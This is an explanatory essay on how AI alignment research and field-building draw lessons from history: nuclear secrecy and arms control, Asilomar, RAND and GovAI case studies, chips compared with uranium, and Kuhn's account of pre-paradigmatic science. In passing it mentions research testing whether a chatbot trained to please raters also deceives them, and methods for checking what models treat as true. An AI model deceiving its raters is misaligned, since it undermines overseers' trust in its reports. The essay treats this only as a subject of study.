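# What the history of science and technology can teach AI alignment researchers and field-builders

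## Why AI safety researchers look to the history of other fields

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which studies how to prevent serious harm from such systems, including harm from accidents and deliberate misuse. Field-building is the effort to enlarge and improve a research field through funding, training, institutions and norms. People who do either kind of work often draw lessons from history about what to publish, when to pause, whom to warn and what to fund. They cite the physicists who built the atomic bomb, the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s and the engineers who ran nuclear power stations.

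AI safety has little track record to guide a researcher testing whether a chatbot that has learnt to please its human raters will also deceive them, or a field-builder deciding which doctoral students to support. The field is young, and its members still disagree about methods. The systems change within months, so a result about one model can be outdated before anyone has repeated the experiment. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying wreckage, but some of the harms that worry AI safety researchers may allow no second try. They therefore look to earlier attempts to prevent a danger before it arrived, which are about the closest thing to evidence that anyone has.

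AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) put the problem in a form that a historian could investigate. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, went looking for past efforts with six features:

- the danger is unlike problems people have met before;
- respected scientists are not very concerned about it;
- the prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change;
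- the remedy is useful against this danger and little else;
- the effort is a single attempt, with few chances to see whether it is working;
- work begins fifteen years or more before the predicted event.

AI Impacts was responding to a suggestion that AI safety work has these features and that very few successful efforts ever had them. Successes may be rare because people seldom tried such efforts, in which case the rarity means little. Or people may have tried often and failed, which would be some reason for pessimism about AI safety. Only a search through the historical cases can show which explanation is right.

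Parts of the list are now out of date. Eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio now publicly warn of catastrophic risk, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes researchers who expect more powerful systems imminently, well within fifteen years. People still worry as much as they did about the most important feature, which is having only one attempt with little feedback.

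### A short history of the practice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on alignment, published two long case studies by the researcher Katja Grace in 2015. One was about Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and tried for years to keep it from people who might misuse it. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and succeeded in reducing its risk. According to MIRI's announcement of the study, *New report*, Grace set out to check whether this was true and whether it was relevant to highly advanced AI.

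The other study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), covers the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Grace first asked how closely that episode resembled current preparations for AI, starting with how new the danger was. MIRI published four interviews alongside the report, two of them with Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the conference. It cautioned that nobody had independently checked the report's conclusions.

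Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how a donor can make a small field grow. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for cases in which philanthropists had deliberately tried to enlarge a young field of research or advocacy. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016, and partly for the quality of the histories he could find. His shorter summary, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics and environmentalism in the United States, animal advocacy, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, and he warned that even his account of bioethics might be substantially wrong.

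In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the proposals that scientists and officials made from 1944 to 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. They wanted to know who supports such schemes and why, how sincere the supporters are, and how likely the main actors are to misunderstand the problem or each other. They chose nuclear technology because policymakers took its power seriously from the moment they learnt of it, many people saw it as a threat to humanity's existence, and states were already competing over it.

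*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) covers how the bomb was built. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, which gave Ord something like a natural experiment. He could compare the national programmes and ask which obstacles were hardest and what success required.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, compared AI with a wider range of technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments and scientists had handled them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others wanted to halt some AI research, much as biologists had once called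 for a halt to some genetic experiments.

A second RAND project, which had little to do with catastrophe, held a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024 (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). The twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, read two descriptions of a flourishing world in 2045 and three histories of how earlier technologies had changed work, growth and monopoly. They then worked backwards from 2045 to the present, a planning method called backcasting. The organisers wanted to learn whether history would make such an exercise both more realistic and more imaginative.

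By then the practice had spread well beyond research institutes. Newcomers can start with AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation that ranges from nuclear arms control to armies' adoption of electricity. A blog post, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), discusses eyewitness accounts of Hiroshima and what they might teach about AI. Hatz counted 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain alone.

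### The episodes people cite

The same few episodes come up repeatedly. The right-hand column gives the usual version of each lesson, which is often simpler than the research supports.

| Episode | Date | What happened | Lesson usually claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | 1939–40 | Szilard persuaded many physicists to withhold results on uranium fission; Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs | Scientists can slow a dangerous technology by keeping quiet, if every laboratory joins in |
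| Manhattan Project | 1941–45 | The United States built and tested an atomic bomb in under four years | A government that commits enough money and people can force a breakthrough |
| Asilomar | 1975 | After a voluntary pause, biologists met in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA | Researchers who spot a danger early can halt and regulate themselves |
| Three Mile Island | 1979 | The core of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted | An industry can learn from an accident if its operators share reports and inspect one another |
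| Computer security ratings | 1983 | The US Department of Defense published criteria for grading the security of computer systems | Official grades push makers towards safer products |
| Nanotechnology | 1980s onwards | Advocates of molecule-by-molecule manufacturing courted the public early and fell out with chemists | A young field should do technical work, and befriend its neighbours, before it seeks publicity |
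| Bioethics | 1960s–80s | Philosophers and theologians took up moral questions that American doctors had neglected | Experts who have prepared in advance shape the law when governments finally ask |

### Conant's case histories

James Bryant Conant led one large trial of the idea that non-specialists can learn what they need from old scientific episodes. Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, had helped run the Manhattan Project as chair of the wartime committee that oversaw the bomb. He came to believe that lawyers, teachers and officials in a modern democracy would keep having to judge the work of scientists, but he did not think they could all learn quantum mechanics. He reasoned that a lay reader could still follow the pioneers of a science in its infancy from one step to the next, because there is little background to master.

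After the war, Conant put together a team to write such histories. These covered the atom, electric charge, and phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Conant thought that, ideally, every prominent citizen would spend a year or more going from one laboratory to another, "looking over the shoulders of research men", and that reading case histories was the nearest practical substitute.

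Matthew Jordan, a doctoral student at Princeton, tells the story in the magazine Asterisk. He calls Conant's approach "naive history of science". It assumes that science advances in a straight line, that people who study this progress can keep it going, and that past science is simple enough to help explain the complicated science of the present. Jordan thinks it failed because knowing the history of chemistry made nobody a better chemist, policymaker or citizen, and because past science turned out to be no simpler than present science. He also blames the programme's dependence on a public that admired science, since by the late 1950s Americans had begun to associate science with nuclear war and poisoned landscapes.

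The first of these reasons is mostly Jordan's judgement, since he doesn't measure what Conant's readers learnt. His claim that the past is no simpler is much better supported, because historians spent the following decades demonstrating it. Conant's former student Thomas Kuhn led this work. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that people get a false picture of science from textbooks, which scientists write to teach and persuade. He also interviewed the physicists who had created quantum mechanics and, on Jordan's account, found them unreliable narrators, which should worry anyone who draws lessons from the memoirs of atomic scientists.

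Sociologists of science took the criticism further. Historians tended to explain false theories by politics or bias and true theories by their truth, and the sociologists proposed to explain both in the same way. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer did this in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) for a seventeenth-century dispute over the vacuum. Robert Boyle claimed to have pumped all the air out of a hollow sphere, but Thomas Hobbes denied that private demonstrations could establish facts. Boyle's theories have lasted, but his pump leaked, his experiments gave inconsistent results, and he and Hobbes had no agreed method for settling the dispute.

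Jordan's simplest example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century there were many designs, such as high-wheelers for sportsmen who wanted speed and low ones for elderly riders who wanted to be near the ground, and nothing showed which would win. A historian who starts from today's bicycle and traces its ancestors sees a tidy series of improvements instead.

Many of the lessons AI safety draws from history start from a known outcome, as the first kind of bicycle history does. A writer who begins at Hiroshima and traces the story back to Szilard already knows which warning deserved attention, but the physicists who heard it in the 1930s did not, and most had heard plenty of other speculative ideas. There are also few cases to draw on. AI Impacts found four examples that fit its six features reasonably well, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are things Szilard did, and the fourth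 is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. AI Impacts could not tell whether Wells was trying to reduce the danger.

A poor comparison can also do harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors.

### Reasons to use history anyway

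Conant's failure only partly applies to AI safety researchers. He wanted his readers to pick up a feel for how discovery works, while AI safety researchers mostly want to know how people behaved, such as whether a secret held after one laboratory refused to keep it, who in Washington read a warning, and why donors backed one field and ignored another. These are questions about institutions, money and persuasion, which professional historians took up after Conant. It is therefore a weak objection to this work that Conant's readers became no better at chemistry. The past was still as tangled as the present, though, and that objection is strong and applies in full.

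People will also keep citing the past whether or not anyone studies it. MIRI and Vermeer both began with comparisons that people were already making and that needed checking. Historians are good at this kind of checking. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich advises readers not to expect too much from simple analogies. She rejects as too simple the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the works in Hatz's review rely on a version of that story when they contrast a united response to the bomb with today's disagreement about AI.

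History can also stretch researchers' imagination. The historians Jordan quotes at the end of his essay now value the past for its complexity, rather than as a simpler version of the present, because it shows that people once had options that now seem unthinkable. For example, Zaidi and Dafoe describe how influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up the country's monopoly on the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Lempert and colleagues believed that history had both broadened and steadied the discussion at their workshop. Their impression is only weak evidence, because they had not designed the workshop to measure this effect. They recommended that later workshops do so.

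The more careful authors claim less for historical cases than their readers sometimes do. Ord treats the story of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can offer hints about dangers and strategies but can't serve as a map. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the period they study is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to pay less attention to the outcome than to the decisions along the way and what the decision-makers believed.

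AI safety researchers can ignore history, borrow a ready-made lesson from it, or study a case properly. Those who reason about AI directly avoid false parallels, but they may repeat mistakes that others have already documented, and they leave the popular versions of Asilomar and Szilard uncorrected. The main problem with a borrowed lesson is that it persuades people quickly without anyone having to study the case. It is probably misleading if it depends entirely on how the story ended, or if the person citing it cannot say what the participants knew at the time. Proper study is slow (Grace's report on Szilard runs to 72 pages), and its conclusions may need too many qualifications to quote in a meeting, but it is the best option when a major decision depends on the comparison.

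## How to test whether a historical case applies

A historical case applies to a present decision if the causes of its outcome are also present now. Resemblance alone doesn't show this. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several of them have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an argument with very weak support. Reid's list is accurate, but it leaves out most of the conditions that allow life on Earth.

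Officials often use the past in much the same way. A 2016 book chapter from Brookings, a Washington policy research institute, describes American policymakers as selective and uncritical in how they use history, and often unaware that they are using it.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how President Johnson's advisers came to send American ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. The advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had fought off an invasion from the north; with Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler; and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten the French. Khong argued that they relied on these comparisons to work out what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake and which options would succeed, whereas sceptics held that officials pick such comparisons to justify decisions they have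 already made.

Khong argues that Korea was the comparison that most influenced American officials deciding on Vietnam. They took it to mean that American force would work but that too much would bring in China, so they favoured gradual escalation. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, neither of which was true of South Vietnam. His colleagues kept using the comparison anyway. Khong's work is strong evidence about how these officials reasoned, but it can't show that they would have stayed out of the war if nobody had mentioned Korea.

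### Six steps

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught senior officials at Harvard how to use history, and their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a method for avoiding such mistakes. NASA's history office later condensed the method into a short outline. Philosophers of science, notably Mary Hesse in the 1960s and Paul Bartha in 2010, asked a related question about when scientists can justifiably reason from one physical system to another. Together, these works suggest a six-step test.

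1. State the decision at hand. Neustadt and May wanted officials to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they merely presumed, and to do so before they looked for precedents. Nobody can settle whether AI is like nuclear weapons, but a government can decide whether to require a licence for large purchases of AI chips.

2. State the lesson as a claim about cause and effect. "The biologists' pause worked" is not yet a lesson. "The pause held because a small group of researchers agreed about the danger" is one, because people can check whether AI researchers are a small group and whether they agree. Hesse required a causal link between the features that two cases share and the feature someone wants to carry over. Bartha accepts any clear connection, including a strong correlation. Benjamin Franklin knew of no mechanism in 1749 when he predicted that metal points would attract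 lightning. He had only a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and he was right. Historians seldom have enough cases for a correlation, so they usually need a cause.

3. List the likenesses and differences in two columns, one for each case, as Hesse did. Philosophers call the known likenesses the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, terms that come from John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of features of the past case that may or may not have a counterpart today. It is often the most useful part of the exercise because it shows people what they still have to find out.

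4. Ask which differences break the cause. The number of likenesses matters little, and an extra one can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that Mars could support life. Mars today is colder than it was 3.5 billion years ago and so more like Antarctica, but cold makes life harder, and the argument works better for the warmer, ancient planet. A single difference can also finish a comparison. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view this became unacceptable when they discovered that the quantity of heat, unlike the quantity of fluid, does not stay constant. Bartha calls a difference of this sort a critical disanalogy. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

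5. Look for cases that went the other way. The supposed cause may have been present in episodes that turned out differently, or absent from episodes that turned out the same.

6. Say what would change your mind. In 1976, after swine flu broke out at an American army base, health officials with the 1918 pandemic in mind considered vaccinating the whole country. At one meeting an adviser named Alexander asked what new information would make the group think again, such as when or where further outbreaks occurred. Neustadt and May report that he never got an answer. The officials went ahead, no further cases appeared, and critics blamed the vaccine for about thirty deaths.

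These steps can help expose a bad comparison, but they can't prove that a comparison is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy, and the obvious candidates would allow absurd arguments. The steps also help people who disagree about a case find out whether they disagree about what caused the outcome or about whether the same cause is present today.

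### Forgotten warnings and missing alternatives

Contrary cases can be hard to find because people remember some kinds of case much better than others. As an invented example, suppose that scientists once issued 200 warnings about new technologies and that 40 proved right. If people today remember 80% of the correct warnings and 10% of the mistaken ones, they remember 32 correct warnings and 16 mistaken ones. Two thirds of the warnings they remember were right, compared with one fifth of all the warnings issued.

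The size of this selection effect depends only on how much more likely people are to remember a correct warning than a mistaken one. In the example they are eight times as likely, which turns true odds of 1 to 4 into apparent odds of 2 to 1. If they were four times as likely, half of the remembered warnings would be correct, and if they were sixteen times as likely, four fifths would be. Nobody knows the real ratio. Researchers can reduce the effect by choosing cases before learning how they turned out, for instance by collecting every warning a particular journal published in a particular decade.

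Even a complete list wouldn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten countries have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer counts this as an unequivocal success for efforts to stop the spread. But that conclusion follows only if Kennedy's forecast was a good guide to what would have happened without those efforts, and nobody can test that.

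Researchers can partly test a causal explanation against the details of the case. If controls on nuclear material are the main reason few countries have the bomb, there should be governments that wanted one, knew roughly how to build it, and gave up or slowed down because they couldn't get uranium or plutonium. If most of the countries without bombs never wanted them, the controls mattered less.

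### Chips and uranium

People who want to control AI through its hardware often argue that computing chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear bombs. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States already restricts exports of such chips. The comparison bears on whether governments should go further and use chips to limit who can build dangerous systems.

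Stated as a causal claim, the lesson is roughly that few countries have nuclear weapons because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, few facilities can make either, and inspectors can find and measure both. A government that controls the material can therefore stop people from building a bomb even if they know how one works. This matters because nuclear secrets did leak. Vermeer notes that the leaks were irreversible, and that efforts to stop the spread of weapons came to focus on physical things that people could monitor.

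| Feature | Uranium and bombs | Chips and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Uranium is radioactive | Chips are not, and are harder to find |
| Supply | Few facilities make weapons-grade material | Few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them |
| Ownership | States held most of the dangerous technology | Private companies lead development |
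| Agreement on the danger | Hiroshima and later weapons tests showed the harm | Experts and governments disagree about the worst harms |
| Threshold | A country either has a bomb or does not | Capability rises by degrees |

The concentrated supply best supports the comparison because it is part of the cause. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz summarises, argue that it gives governments control over hardware that they don't have over data or algorithms. How long that control will last belongs in the neutral analogy, since it depends on how soon other countries and companies can make comparable chips. Vermeer adds that control may become impossible if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

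Poor detectability makes control harder, but probably not impossible. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control. Baker thought checking compliance with AI treaties could become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and someone develops the methods in advance.

The comparison between chips and uranium does fail, however, when someone can copy a trained model. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learnt. Someone who steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium to build it, but copied weights are the finished product. Running the model takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

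For model weights, encryption is a closer precedent than uranium, and attempts to control it were less successful. Vermeer describes how the American government tried to stop the spread of encryption software with export controls, but people still shared the algorithms and open-source programs, and free speech protections put the controls' legal basis in doubt. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

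Private ownership of a technology changes the politics of controlling it more than the mechanics. In 1946 the US Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material. A government that wants to control chips, however, has to regulate companies that sell and use them for ordinary business, and it can expect those companies to resist.

Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no threshold comparable to possessing a nuclear bomb. Even an old, crude bomb has enormous consequences for a country's standing, they argue, whereas the strategic value of AI is continuous. Inspectors would therefore have no obvious quantity of computing to forbid. Röhrlich partly answers this objection in her essay for RWTH Aachen. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which people had to settle through political,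 legal and technical negotiation. Governments could negotiate a limit on computing too, though they would probably have to revise it often because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Governments may be able to limit who trains the most capable models, as long as few suppliers can make the necessary chips and developers keep their weights from leaking. This claim would be wrong if a group without access to restricted chips trained a model as good as the leaders', and doubtful if developers repeatedly lost control of their weights. It would be more credible if inspectors in a trial accounted for nearly all the chips in one country.

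### An atomic agency for AI

Somebody would have to check that countries and companies obeyed such limits. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects facilities to make sure countries don't divert material to weapons. Like Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported international oversight of AI. Horowitz and Kahn report that when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer, he replied by advocating an international institution to govern AI.

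The order of events in the nuclear case gives some reason to think that restraint had to come first, although supporters of the model assume that an agency of this kind brings it about. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and countries did not sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz discusses, argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from anyone else. An earlier proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. If they are right, an agency founded before the main AI powers see a common interest would lack what made the IAEA useful.

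The IAEA's founders also had mixed motives. The agency grew out of Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Röhrlich describes the programme as partly an attempt to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, and partly one to make nuclear development respectable and draw attention away from its military side. Vermeer thinks that it probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced many parts of the system that now restrains them. An AI agency that shared technology in return for inspections could likewise speed up the spread of dangerous AI while helping to build the system that restrains it.

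Hatz reports that critics of the proposal often point to the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and to how much harder software is to monitor than nuclear material. Another common objection is that people don't agree about the risk. Vermeer observed in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war, and thought that speculative or ambiguous risks were unlikely to produce a strong consensus. The difference is real, but smaller than the popular story of a world united by Hiroshima suggests. Röhrlich points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the agency's founders as the future of AI looks now, and that several leading figures then believed they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading. Governments eventually adopted arrangements they were willing to accept, although more reliable ones were available.

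Speed may be the more serious difference. States took twelve years to build the agency and survived the delay, but AI could change a great deal in that time. A government that likes the model can wait for the leading powers to agree, which would give an agency real authority, or begin with technical standards and trial inspections, which need less political trust. Waiting has gone wrong if capabilities keep advancing while negotiators argue about an agency's powers, and so has starting small if the new body has no access to the systems it is supposed to inspect.

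### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer asked which kind of AI each of his four precedents would suit, rather than choosing a single precedent. He rated the precedents on the features he thought most relevant to governing a technology. He rated genetic engineering as it was in the 1970s.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
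| Dual use (military and civilian) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then described three possible futures. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored, governments could borrow from nuclear governance. He suggested an agency designed to let other countries benefit from AI without building their own research infrastructure. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies that work by consensus, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommended something like the governance of genetic engineering, in which trusted bodies such as the American National Academies turned researchers' shared norms into guidelines.

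This improves on using a single precedent, because "AI" covers many systems and the right precedent may change as they do. But the recommendation for cheap, dangerous AI doesn't follow from the ratings. If governments couldn't control the hardware, such AI would match encryption on all four features and genetic engineering on only two. Vermeer prefers the genetic model because aggressive controls on encryption set national security against economic interests and eventually failed. That is a good reason not to repeat those controls, but it doesn't show that the biologists' methods would succeed.

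Vermeer's history of genetic engineering is more helpful here than the ratings because it includes a call for restraint that failed. Researchers universally observed the pause of the 1970s. When scientists later called for a halt to heritable changes to human embryos, a Chinese researcher went ahead and announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Other researchers knew of his work and didn't stop it. Vermeer notes that the earlier debate involved a relatively small community and a narrow set of technical safety questions. The later one involved many more people, larger commercial interests and ethical disagreements. The AI debate resembles the later one in most of these respects, which is a reason to expect voluntary norms to be weaker for AI than they were in the 1970s.

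### Uses that need less likeness

When a comparison fails, a researcher can drop it or, as with chips, narrow it. Hatz argues that they can also use the case for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. She reviewed how researchers use nuclear history. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works, and followed up their reference lists. She kept works that set out to inform AI governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that made no recommendations about AI or discussed the comparison without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case.

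These rules favour authors who found nuclear history useful, so although the review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, it is weak evidence of how often the comparison leads them to the right answer.

Hatz sorted the 43 works into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international rivalry and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Researchers tend to take warnings from the failures of the 1940s, but those who study nuclear power regulation are fairly optimistic that AI can build on proven methods. Over time, researchers have turned from the first years of the bomb to later treaties and regulators. Hatz worries that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

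She finds that nuclear history gives researchers a conceptual language. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. Borrowing the term is a conceptual analogy and needs little justification, but predicting that sabotage would deter an AI race as nuclear retaliation deterred war is a causal claim. Anyone who makes it has to show that states could detect a rival's progress in time and disable its systems.

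Nuclear history also provides warnings about what fails. Ord, for instance, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against plans that put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since secrecy might not keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it. Hatz is right that such a warning doesn't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike overall, and that finding out why a nuclear policy won't suit AI is itself a lesson. But the two must be closely alike in the respect the warning depends on. Ord's warning depends on whether spies and leaks would spread AI secrets about as fast as they spread nuclear ones.

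Hatz's remaining use for historical cases is to widen the range of policies people will consider. In the 1940s Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American report proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz writes that such precedents legitimise equally ambitious ideas for AI, such as an international monopoly over computing resources.

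Whether the events of the 1940s count as evidence depends on the claim. They are good evidence against the claim that a leading power would never discuss giving up a monopoly on a decisive weapon, because one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling an idea plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it deserves further investigation. The events of the 1940s give some reason to investigate a similar proposal for AI, but they don't make it more likely that governments would adopt the proposal or that it would work, since none of the plans for international ownership of atomic energy took effect.

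The same record would also make much worse ideas look respectable. Some Americans in those years openly discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal, and nobody thinks this makes preventive war a promising policy for AI. It is also uncertain whether history widens people's imagination at all, a question Lempert and colleagues left for later workshops to test. This use of history shows only that leaders have considered a bold idea before. Beyond that, it is persuasion, and it has gone too far when an advocate of an international chip monopoly, asked whether it would work, replies that Bohr once proposed something similar.

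## Starting research before the field has agreed methods

People who join AI alignment have to choose how to work before the field has agreed what counts as a good result. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised agents. Others train a chatbot to misbehave and then try to correct it, or examine the network inside a model to see how it reaches its answers. They disagree about methods partly because they disagree about the problem, which could be how to state what people want, how to make a system pursue it, or how to tell whether the system is doing so. Many of them call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that comes from Thomas Kuhn.

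### Kuhn's account

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a group of scientists accepts as the model for its further work. The achievement has to be impressive enough to win lasting supporters from rival approaches, and unfinished enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's book on electricity both met these conditions. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science". One role of a paradigm in normal science is to supply scientists with puzzles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. If scientists keep failing to solve important puzzles, they may eventually replace the paradigm, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

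Before a field has its first paradigm, each writer has to build the subject from its foundations and spends as much effort answering other schools as studying nature. Nobody knows which facts matter, so people collect whatever is easy to find. Seventeenth-century catalogues of facts about heat included heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, and the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complicated to explain. People also leave out facts that seem irrelevant. Nearly all the early writers on electricity left out that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because they took the bounce for a mechanical effect.

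Electricity is Kuhn's main example. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of it as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction was basic and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and several of them tried to bottle it. At least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win acceptance for his theory, although he never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped arguing about fundamentals and began to build special equipment for more detailed work.

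Alignment research resembles the study of electricity before Franklin in some ways. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition written for people in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), uses the term for a field whose members have no agreed concepts, theories or methods but roughly agree on which problems to solve. People often use the term more loosely. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarks that people who use it don't seem to share a precise meaning and that most don't seem to have read Kuhn.

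Two exceptions that Kuhn made leave the diagnosis less certain. He excluded fields such as biochemistry, which formed out of specialities that were already mature. Alignment researchers who experiment on language models take most of their methods from machine learning, so their part of the field may be closer to biochemistry than to the early study of electricity. Kuhn also noticed that new sciences usually acquire journals, societies and a place in the curriculum around the time of their first paradigm, but he excepted fields like medicine and technology, which exist to meet an outside need. Alignment also exists to meet an outside need, so a new alignment journal or degree course is weak evidence that researchers have settled on a theory.

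Kuhn's history of the Leyden jar suggests an approach for researchers in a young science, although he was describing how sciences develop rather than giving advice. The jar was a striking puzzle, and solving it helped Franklin more than restating his assumptions would have. An alignment researcher could likewise ask people in rival programmes which problem they would most like solved, and then try to solve it.

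Kuhn also gives a reason not to hurry to accept a paradigm. A profession that has accepted one ignores those who refuse to adopt it and often suppresses new findings that threaten its basic commitments. Early electrical researchers could tolerate this because they had decades to correct their mistakes.

### Alchemy, phlogiston and archaeology

Several writers have looked to chemistry for the point at which a confused field became a science. *Alignment's phlogiston* compares alignment researchers with alchemists, who were unsure of their methods but agreed on aims such as eternal youth and the transmutation of metals. Both groups hoped to make something that did not yet exist and would transform human life. This comparison only describes alignment, and drawing advice from it would require working out what turned alchemy into chemistry, a question the paper leaves open.

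*AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* advises newcomers to ignore the field's lack of results and the oddness of some of its members, stop reading the existing literature, and write down their own ideas first. The essay credits the rise of chemistry to better techniques and equipment and to the systematic study of materials, but none of these is a reason to stop reading. Chemists kept using the alchemists' stills, furnaces and acids, so anyone who had ignored everything the alchemists knew would have started at a disadvantage.

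The alchemy comparison also suffers from the selection effect described earlier, because people remember the confused fields that became sciences. Kuhn mentions astrology, which was once part of astronomy and later continued in growing isolation from science. Astrologers could have found the history of chemistry just as encouraging. Chemists also never achieved the alchemists' goal of making gold. They discovered many other useful things, but alignment researchers who did that without solving alignment would have failed at the task that brought them into the field.

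The essay's better argument comes from AI research itself. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched the internal activity of language models for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. With it, they could learn something about what a model treated as true without people labelling the answers. The essay's author regards this as a first practical step towards checking systems that people don't understand. That is a good reason to think the field was improving, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with alchemy.

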